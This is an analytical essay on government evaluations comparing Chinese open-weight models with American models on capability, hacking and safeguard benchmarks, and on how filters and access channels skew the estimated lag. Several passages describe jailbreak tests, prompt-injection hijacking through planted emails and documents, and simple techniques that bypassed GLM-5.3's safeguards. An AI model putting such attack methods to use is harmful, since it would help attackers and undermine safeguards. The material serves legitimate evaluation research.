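CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results. That is a good safeguard against choosing tests because DeepSeek does badly on them, but it covers only the ability score, which uses all nine benchmarks. It doesn't cover the chart contrasting DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's, because the caption describes CAISI's group as tests on which V4 Pro lags. The mathematics contests, where V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5, don't fit that description. Committing in advance also doesn't establish that the mix of tests was fair. CAISI could have known how American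 models performed on each test before it settled the list, and it decided that abstract reasoning should count as much as all of mathematics.

### Whether the gap is widening

Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing that the American lead was growing. So did The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which contrasted the chart with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where the gap had stayed fairly constant. In its text, CAISI gives a single figure of roughly eight months and doesn't claim that the lag is growing.

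Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the gap in points with the lag in months. In an invented example, China always trails by exactly eight months. If American models gain 30 points a month, the gap is 240 points. If they speed up to 60 points a month, the gap grows to 480 points, although the lag is still eight months.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the gap has been 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek's R1, according to Brand and Lambert. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind that index. Like CAISI's method, it places models and tests on one scale, but it uses whole benchmark scores, while CAISI uses results on individual tasks. Because the statistics are so similar, the difference between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's eight months more likely comes from which tests each group used and how it ran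 them. Only CAISI can run PortBench, one of the three tests that separate V4 Pro from the American models.

CAISI's own lag estimates aren't directly comparable either. In July it matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. But by then it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, from the suite. Without that test, V4 Pro's average deficit to Opus 4.6 falls from 7.7 percentage points to 5.3. Some of the improvement from eight months to six could therefore come from the change of tests, so the two estimates don't show whether China is catching up.

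A change in access could also create a false trend. If access affects every score on a line equally, it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But if CAISI tested the older American models with filters on and the newer ones with filters off, the older hacking scores would be too low and the American line too steep. The lead would then appear to widen partly because CAISI had gained better access. CAISI hasn't published enough about its older tests to rule this out. UK AISI, which measured hacking alone, found that the lag of open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

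Evidence from autumn 2026 was mixed. In September, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". It also reported that Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July but had since dropped to ninth as American companies released new models. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that pushed Chinese models slightly further down, so that gap isn't directly comparable with July's. Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and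 a projection that the lag could reach nine months if American restrictions on chips and on copying from American models take hold.

These sources disagree much more about the trend than about who is ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the previous year consistently showed Chinese models behind, even while people described China as catching up or winning.

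## GLM-5.2: American models tested with their filters switched off

When CAISI compared V4 Pro with American models in May 2026, it didn't say whether the American developers' filters were on. It gave much more detail in its next assessment, which covered GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June.

CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In hacking, it scored about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. The British AI Security Institute also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on tests of specific hacking skills.

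### One set-up for GLM-5.2 and two for its rivals

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled, "to reduce refusals and enable measurement of ...". For the security and safeguard tests, it used the public versions of GPT-5.5 and three Opus models, including any subject-specific filters the developers had set up. It used the same set-up for GLM-5.2 in both groups of tests.

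| | Capability tests | Security and safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Self-hosted 8-bit weights, no filters | Self-hosted 8-bit weights, no filters |
| American models | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud APIs, filters off | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud APIs, filters on |
| Trained refusals | In place in every model | In place in every model |

The results for GLM-5.2 can be read together because they all describe the same version of the model. The results for GPT-5.5 come from two versions, and combining them would suggest a model with the unfiltered version's hacking ability and the public version's safeguards, which no customer can buy. Mythos Preview has capability scores but no safeguard results.

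### Which model is the most capable

The table gives the capability scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
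| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 keeps up in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, but falls well behind in hacking and on PortBench. The ExploitBench scores understate its deficit in hacking. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model can earn up to 16 flags on each one. Two of the 16 are for running the flawed code at all, which mostly takes a careful reading of the patch. If every model earned both of those flags on every flaw, those flags account for 12.5 points of each score, which leaves 8.9 points from the harder stages for GLM-5.2, 28.2 for GPT-5.5 and 44.7 for Mythos Preview.

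Switching off the filters makes this a fairer comparison of ability, because it removes a handicap that only the American models had.

CAISI didn't publish capability scores for the public versions, so the size of the handicap is unknown, but the creators of the benchmark provide a clue. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, ran GPT-5.5 through its ordinary API. In one set of runs they used automatic coaching, which prompts a model that stalls or stops early, and CAISI used coaching too. GPT-5.5 reached the flawed code on all 41 flaws, triggered the bug on 32 and gained some control over the engine's memory on 22. It got past the engine's protective sandbox on one and never took control of the program. These five stages have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2 flags. Even if GPT-5.5 earned every flag at each stage it reached, its score would have been:

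**(41 × 2 + 32 × 3 + 22 × 4 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 2) / (41 × 16) = 271 / 656 ≈ 41.3%**

CAISI's score for the unfiltered version, 40.7%, is almost at that ceiling. The true figure for the public version was very likely lower, especially since Lee and Brumley counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 therefore probably scored higher in CAISI's test than in theirs, and the missing filters may be one reason. But CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own software and may have chosen a different reasoning setting, so the difference can't be attributed to filters alone.

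Coaching may also have widened the gap. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 gained some control over the engine's memory on 13 flaws without coaching and 22 with it, while GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, stayed at three. If GLM-5.2 responds to coaching as its predecessor did, CAISI's decision to coach every model helped GPT-5.5 more than GLM-5.2. That advantage would come from elicitation, regardless of who ran the servers.

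The American models' training to refuse some requests could still have lowered their scores, since CAISI left it in place and wrote only that disabling the filters would "reduce" refusals. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used in a separate safeguard test. If unequal access still affected the results on this benchmark, it therefore probably made the American lead look too small.

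The four-month lag in hacking is less certain. It depends on Opus 4.6, but CAISI names only Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as models it tested with filters disabled. If CAISI tested Opus 4.6 with filters on, the model's hacking score may be too low, and GLM-5.2 should be matched with an older model. Matching it with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, would make the lag seven months. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.2 and the overall lag of six months, though less strongly, because hacking is only one of the four domains behind that estimate.

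A fault in the way CAISI ran GLM-5.2 would have the opposite effect, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. Z.ai had a strong incentive to run its own model well, yet it reported a similar gap on NL2Repo, another software test. Its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (2026), lists 48.9 for GLM-5.2 and 69.7 for Opus 4.8, a difference of 20.8 points.

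Scores can still vary slightly between runs. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, about 2.6 points above the first result and well outside its stated error of 0.9. A shift that size would hardly matter to a gap of 17 points or more.

### Mythos Preview and the meaning of the frontier

With the filters disabled, CAISI also tested a version of GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't get. A security company choosing a model to help its staff build test exploits would use GPT-5.5 with its filters on. If the filters cut GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score by nearly half, it would score about the same as GLM-5.2. A drop that large is plausible, because a filter that stops a task early also prevents the model from completing any later steps.

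Some private tests found a much smaller gap between the models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks or finding flaws. If the companies used ordinary commercial accounts, the American models' filters may have narrowed the gap. GLM-5.2 may also be better at finding flaws than at building attacks that exploit them, which is a different skill.

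Most customers couldn't get Mythos Preview even with filters, because Anthropic limited its release to Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. Participants used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

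Including Mythos Preview makes a large difference on one benchmark, ExploitBench, where it leads GLM-5.2 by 35.8 points, compared with 19.3 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench the two models' leads are almost equal, at 38.4 and 36.3 points, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond GPT-5.5 is ahead of Mythos Preview.

If "the American frontier" means the best models American companies have built, leaving out Mythos Preview would be misleading. But then the Chinese side should include the best models Chinese companies have built, and CAISI can download only the ones they publish. Z.ai or DeepSeek may have had a stronger model in July that nobody outside the company could test. Comparing a restricted American model with a published Chinese one could therefore overstate America's lead by an amount no outsider can estimate.

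The estimates of six and four months mostly avoid this problem. They come from matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and adding a much stronger model to CAISI's chart barely changes which older model GLM-5.2 resembles. The problem can affect the trend lines through each country's leading models more, because a restricted model with a record score can make the American line steeper.

### The prompt from Z.ai

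GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt contains instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, but no advice about mathematics. It may make the model more careful, or it may just make the final answer easier for the grading software to find, but CAISI doesn't say which.

Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 89 to 94% on OTIS-AIME, 86 to 91% on PUMaC and 88 to 93% on SMT. It would have come last on all three tests among the models in CAISI's table, which also includes V4 Pro. With the prompt, it beats Opus 4.8 on two of them. A reader of the lower scores could easily have concluded that GLM-5.2 was weak at mathematics.

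A few lines of text missed by the testers would have a smaller effect on the overall lag. If CAISI weighted the four domains in this assessment equally, as it did the five in May, losing 5 to 10 percentage points in mathematics would lower the average by 1.25 to 2.5 percentage points. At May's rate of 23 to 26 ability points per percentage point, the model would lose roughly 30 to 65 ability points, and the lag would grow by between half a month and two months.

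CAISI doesn't make clear whether the American models received the same prompt. After rounding, GPT-5.5's mathematics scores match those from May, so CAISI probably reused results from before GLM-5.2 existed. The prompt could have raised GPT-5.5's scores only slightly, since they were already between 96 and 100%.

Z.ai's guidance was public, and CAISI found the prompt on the model's Hugging Face page. It chose the 8-bit version based on an OpenRouter listing. CAISI doesn't mention any contact with Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to explain how to load their weights, because CAISI used their models through cloud services that were already running them.

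The only special help from American developers that CAISI documents in this assessment is access to versions of their models with filters disabled. Anthropic worked closely with government testers in 2025, but that work was meant to improve safeguards. Neither Anthropic's account of it nor CAISI's assessment shows that an American company supplied better prompts or advised CAISI on how to raise the company's capability scores. CAISI lists the settings it used for GLM-5.2 but not the reasoning settings for the American models, so outsiders can't check whether those models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

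Public guidance also has limits. According to *GLM-5.2-FP8*, Z.ai used a tailored prompt for one of its software benchmarks and ran another in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with up to 2,000 turns per task. CAISI ran its own software and hacking tests in a general-purpose harness. If better instructions helped GLM-5.2 as much on PortBench as they did in mathematics, its score would rise by 2 to 4 points, a small part of the 19-point gap with Opus 4.8, though a prompt could have a quite different effect on a long task.

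### Which product is safer

The second group of tests, in which the American models had their public filters on, is the relevant one for a buyer. GLM-5.2 did better in these tests than the DeepSeek models of 2025 might have suggested.

CAISI first sent each model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a company's defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. Since GLM-5.2 had no filters, the refusals came from its training. The test is small, so each request counts for more than 3 percentage points.

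GLM-5.2 also did well in the hijacking tests, where none of the attacks succeeded against it. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated workspace and planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and situation, it used whichever of 31 public attacks worked best.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking.

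GLM-5.2 did worst on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. The difference in access matters most here, because filters for dangerous biology may have stopped many of the American answers. The results can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic also trained their models to refuse more. CAISI graded whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer counted against a model as much as useful instructions did.

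An ordinary American service is safer on biology than GLM-5.2 running on a company's own servers, and probably somewhat safer against new hijacking attacks. The company could narrow the biology gap by adding its own biology filter to GLM-5.2.

### Which model gives an attacker more help

CAISI collected much of the evidence needed to answer this question, but its results are not fully comparable. In one safeguard test, it gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks with the American models' filters on and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused in this test. It did refuse most requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it would work on an attack against Chrome's engine when the task didn't state one.

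GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 21.4% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an attacker can get from it by prompting alone. An attacker with a private copy could also remove its remaining refusals or retrain it for hacking.

There is no comparable figure for GPT-5.5. Its 40.7% comes from a version attackers can't get, and the safeguard test measured how long the public version kept working, not how powerful an attack it built. Lee and Brumley's timings help connect the two. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview gained its first control over the engine's memory within about 40 turns and could run its own code after 110 to 200. A filter that stopped a similarly fast model at message 20 might leave the attacker with only a crash, while one that stopped it at message 250 would be too late to prevent it from running code. Attackers can also start again with different wording, though a provider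 may notice and ban them.

Attackers also had other open-weight models before June, so GLM-5.2's full ability overstates the danger it adds. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, about 7 points above CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. CAISI lists no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro, so it isn't clear how much GLM-5.2 added to attackers' ability to do the harder work of building exploits.

Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison when it tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic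 has an interest in these results because it sells a competing product, but if they are right, an attacker could get more practical help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

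## The British and joint cyber tests of July 2026

On 17 July, the day CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment, the British AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The study covers only hacking. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

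The institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders who have the strongest closed models can look for weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the same safeguards. If unequal access made the gap look longer than it is, defenders would overestimate how much time they have.

### Short tasks and a long attack

The first test used 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 were suited to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute compared the models' average success rates.

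The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the main measure was the average number of steps completed.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
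| The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model in hacking even then. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

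The institute considers the network attack weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A badly hosted model could show the same pattern because of faulty tool calls or lost reasoning.

The token limit on the short tasks probably didn't hide differences between the models, as small limits can. When the institute repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

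Outsiders have no similar way to check the claim that the gap has narrowed. The figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and the institute hasn't published the test scores.

The institute warns against applying its results to other abilities. The gap can vary by ability, as in CAISI's estimates that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The institute also says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

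### How UK AISI reached the models

The only information about access is in a footnote on costs. The institute "did not use first-party providers" for the open-weight models, which rules out Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own APIs. It may have hosted the weights itself or paid another company to run them. It must have used the closed models through a service, but it doesn't name the service or say whether the developers had turned off their filters.

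If the filters were on, they may have lowered the closed models' scores. GLM-5.2 would then appear to match a newer model than it really does, and its true lag would be longer than four months. Opus 4.6 got further than GLM-5.2 in the network attack, so a filter evidently didn't stop it early, but filters could still have blocked some of the short tasks.

The other known differences would make the lag look too long. The institute didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. V4 Pro also refused some tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, though the testers got past the refusals by asking again. They don't say whether they did the same when closed models refused.

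The route matters more for the cost estimates, because the institute used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

The $1.19 cost for V4 Pro depends heavily on those prices. At DeepSeek's May prices, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45 even if all of them were cached input, so the institute must have used a lower price. It must also have counted nearly all the tokens as cached. If they had all been new input at May's price, the run would have cost $174, about twice as much as with Opus. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's service could get the low price, but one who runs a private copy to avoid monitoring would pay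 for chips and electricity instead.

### What the two institutes' agreement shows

CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. They used different tasks, so the result probably doesn't depend on one institute's choice of test. A mistake by only one institute, such as a wrong setting on CAISI's servers, is also unlikely to have changed the result much.

But the two could still be wrong in the same way. Each estimate is the true lag plus any error the institutes share, plus any error of that institute's own. When one estimate is subtracted from the other, the true lag and the shared error cancel out:

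**CAISI's lag − UK AISI's lag = CAISI's own error − UK AISI's own error**

Close agreement therefore suggests that the separate errors are small or happen to be similar, but it gives no information about the shared error. If filters made Opus 4.6 fail the same share of tasks in both tests, both institutes would report a lag of four months even though the true lag was longer.

That could have happened, because neither institute says it tested Opus 4.6 with its filters off. The two institutes also agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute built Inspect, the testing software whose basic agent CAISI used for GLM-5.2, and probably ran its own tests on Inspect too. If that agent suits Claude models better than GLM-5.2, both institutes would have overestimated the lag.

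The match is also imprecise. GLM-5.2 can only be matched with existing models, and strong closed models come out only every few months, so the institutes could disagree slightly about GLM-5.2's ability and still choose Opus 4.6.

CAISI and UK AISI were further apart on V4 Pro. CAISI put the model's overall lag at eight months, while UK AISI put its lag on the short hacking tasks at five months. The two figures cover different skills, so they neither contradict nor confirm each other.

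### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later. They found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. The table combines figures from the assessment with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

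| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

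One success in ten runs is a very rough measure of reliability, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true completion rate from under 1% to about 45%. The gap of 11.5 steps is firmer evidence that K3 trailed the American models. The best two American models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs.

### Weights or an API

The institutes don't say how they accessed K3, but they almost certainly used an API. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released them after the test. UK AISI had said on 17 July that it would test K3 once the weights were public. Moonshot could have given the institutes an early copy, but nothing suggests it did.

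The testers normally run a Chinese model on their own servers with no filters. This time they probably ran K3 through a service that could have had filters, while the American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled. Any filter on the service could have lowered K3's scores and made the American lead look larger than it was.

K3's safeguards probably had little effect on the test results. The institutes report that the safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. This finding about safeguards is broader than CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, which covered only the weights. If the testers used Moonshot's own API, neither K3's training nor Moonshot's filters prevented the work. However, the institutes didn't publish a count of refusals or interrupted tasks, so the safeguards may have blocked some of the work.

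Moonshot's own API would also have carried less risk of errors in running the model than a third-party host. The company's earlier Kimi models made far more valid tool calls on its API than on other servers.

The API may explain why the assessment was so narrow. The institutes write that they ran only a "selective set" of hacking tests because of K3's "hosting setup". Limits on how many requests the service accepted, or a lack of time, are more likely explanations than reluctance to send secret questions to Moonshot. That reluctance can't be the whole reason, because the institutes also left out CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

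The quick assessment left out most of what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, including software, science, mathematics and resistance to hijacking. The institutes didn't test K3 on UK AISI's 70 short tasks, so they couldn't place it on the scale used for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in the lag study. They didn't give a lag in months, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was based only on ExploitBench. By late October, UK AISI had listed no further test of K3 on its blog.

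### GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own. Neither institute explains the difference.

CAISI's score must be an average of several runs. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags on each of 41 flaws, or 656 in all. A single run that captured 140 flags would score 21.3%, and one that captured 141 would score 21.5%, so no single run could score 21.4%. CAISI's stated error of 0.9 points fits three runs, if CAISI treated each flag as an independent trial:

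**√(0.214 × 0.786 / (3 × 656)) ≈ 0.009**

The same formula also gives the stated error of 1.1 points for all three American models in CAISI's table.

Lee and Brumley's paper uses a more generous rule, crediting a model with every flag it captures in any of three attempts, so the result can never be lower than the average. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's public leaderboard uses the average. The joint assessment reports K3's results as a number of "samples" out of 41, which suggests one result per flaw rather than three. If the institutes switched to the more generous rule, GLM-5.2 would have needed only about 20 extra flags to reach 24.4%.

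That seems the most likely explanation, but there are others. If both scores have an error of 0.9 points, chance alone would produce a difference of 3 points only about 2% of the time. The institutes may also have accessed GLM-5.2 differently for the joint test, for example through an outside host or with uncompressed weights. If so, the difference in access would explain some of the 3 points.

A change in coaching is a less likely explanation. CAISI already coached models that stalled, and turning the coaching off would probably have lowered the score. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GLM 5.1 triggered 13 flaws without coaching and 16 with it.

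Z.ai's model card for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, also lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and K3 at 32.2%. Those scores match the joint assessment exactly, so Z.ai probably copied them, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The three-point difference between the two scores is small compared with K3's 44-point deficit to the American models. It matters more when comparing the Chinese models, because K3 leads GLM-5.2 by only 7.8 points with one score and 10.8 with the other.

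### The unnamed American models

The institutes call the American models "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" but don't name them or say how many they averaged. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the models were unnamed, but much other coverage called them the leading US models.

The gap depends heavily on which models K3 is compared with. K3 trails the unnamed group by 44 points. Against the scores in CAISI's own assessment, which was published six days earlier and also run with filters off, it trails Opus 4.8 by about 6 points, GPT-5.5 by 9 and Mythos Preview by 25.

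Readers can try to guess which models were in the group. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones in UK AISI's July study, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai's model card gives ExploitBench scores of 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Those two scores average 77.3%, about a point above the group's figure, and Z.ai doesn't say where the scores came from.

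Even an older model can't be ruled out by score alone, because Mythos Preview's coached runs could have earned as much as 77.9% under Lee and Brumley's generous rule. The institutes' phrase "most recent" suggests newer models, but an outsider can't tell how much of the rise from Mythos Preview's 57.2% in CAISI's assessment to 76.2% comes from better models and how much from different scoring.

Without the models' names, nobody can look up release dates to calculate a lag, or check whether the same models made up the average on both tests or whether one exceptional model raised it. Customers with access to the public versions don't know which ones to test for comparison.

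A checkable comparison would need to give the model's version and the test date as well as its name, because developers can change a model without renaming it. The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates.

Outsiders would still depend on the developer for some closed models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic itself ran all the Claude models for the public ExploitBench results. It then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This is weaker than an independent test, but it gives readers a result to compare with CAISI's named score for Mythos Preview, which they don't have for the 76.2% figure.

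The Chinese models' results are much easier to check because ExploitBench and the weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 are public. A laboratory with enough chips can rerun the benchmark on both models.

The institutes don't explain why they withheld the names. Developers may not want to advertise how well their models can attack software when run without filters. But CAISI had already published such scores for three named models that month, so secrecy wasn't always a condition of access.

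### Hacking scores and general ability

K3's weak hacking scores may partly reflect what Moonshot trained it on. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training K3 on Fable's answers. According to The Decoder, this could explain why K3 does better on general tests than in hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and would have kept answers to them out of the training data. The theory is plausible, but the test results can't confirm it, because K3 could have scored the same if Moonshot had put little effort into training it to hack.

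Targeted training can change hacking ability quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its August model, on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although both models have the same base and came out two months apart. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and combined results from three runs, so part of the 30-point rise may come from the testing method.

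In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the institutes test that model and find a longer lag in hacking, the result may reflect Moonshot's decision rather than a slowdown in Chinese AI.

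## Test designs that would hold access constant

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers in July 2026. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, almost certainly through an API. No official comparison includes scores for the same model from both routes, so nobody can calculate the effect of access by comparing the two. The table sorts the tested models by country and access channel.

| | Weights on the tester's servers | API |
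|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | V4 Pro, GLM-5.2; probably DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Almost certainly Kimi K3 |
| American models | Possibly gpt-oss | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview; almost certainly GPT-5 and Opus 4 |

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, but it didn't say whether it used its own servers or an outside host.

Nearly all the results come from Chinese models on the tester's servers and American models on an API. Country and channel change together, so the scores can't separate their effects. Running the Chinese model through an API as well would split the measured gap in two:

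**American on API − Chinese self-hosted = (American on API − Chinese on API) + (Chinese on API − Chinese self-hosted)**

Suppose an American model scores 61 through an API, and a Chinese model scores 42 on the tester's own servers and 46 through an API. The gap is 19 points when the Chinese model runs on the tester's servers and 15 when both models run through APIs, so 4 points of the original gap come from the difference in access.

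The bottom-left cell is harder to fill because no tester can download GPT-5.5. Testers can use an American open-weight model instead, but that test would show only how well they run models.

### The foreign developer's own API

If a tester sends the tasks to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API, the developer loads the weights and handles the tool calls. A mistake on the tester's servers can no longer lower the score, but the developer's filters can:

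**API score − self-hosted score = points lost to the tester's set-up − points lost to the developer's filters**

If a faulty set-up lowers the score of the tester's own copy by 5 points and filters lower the API score by 5 points, the two scores match and the comparison reveals neither problem. Testers can separate the two problems by including tasks that filters are unlikely to block, such as mathematics or ordinary software repairs. A higher API score on these tasks suggests a fault in the tester's set-up. If the scores on these tasks match but the API refuses more questions about dangerous biology, filters are the more likely cause.

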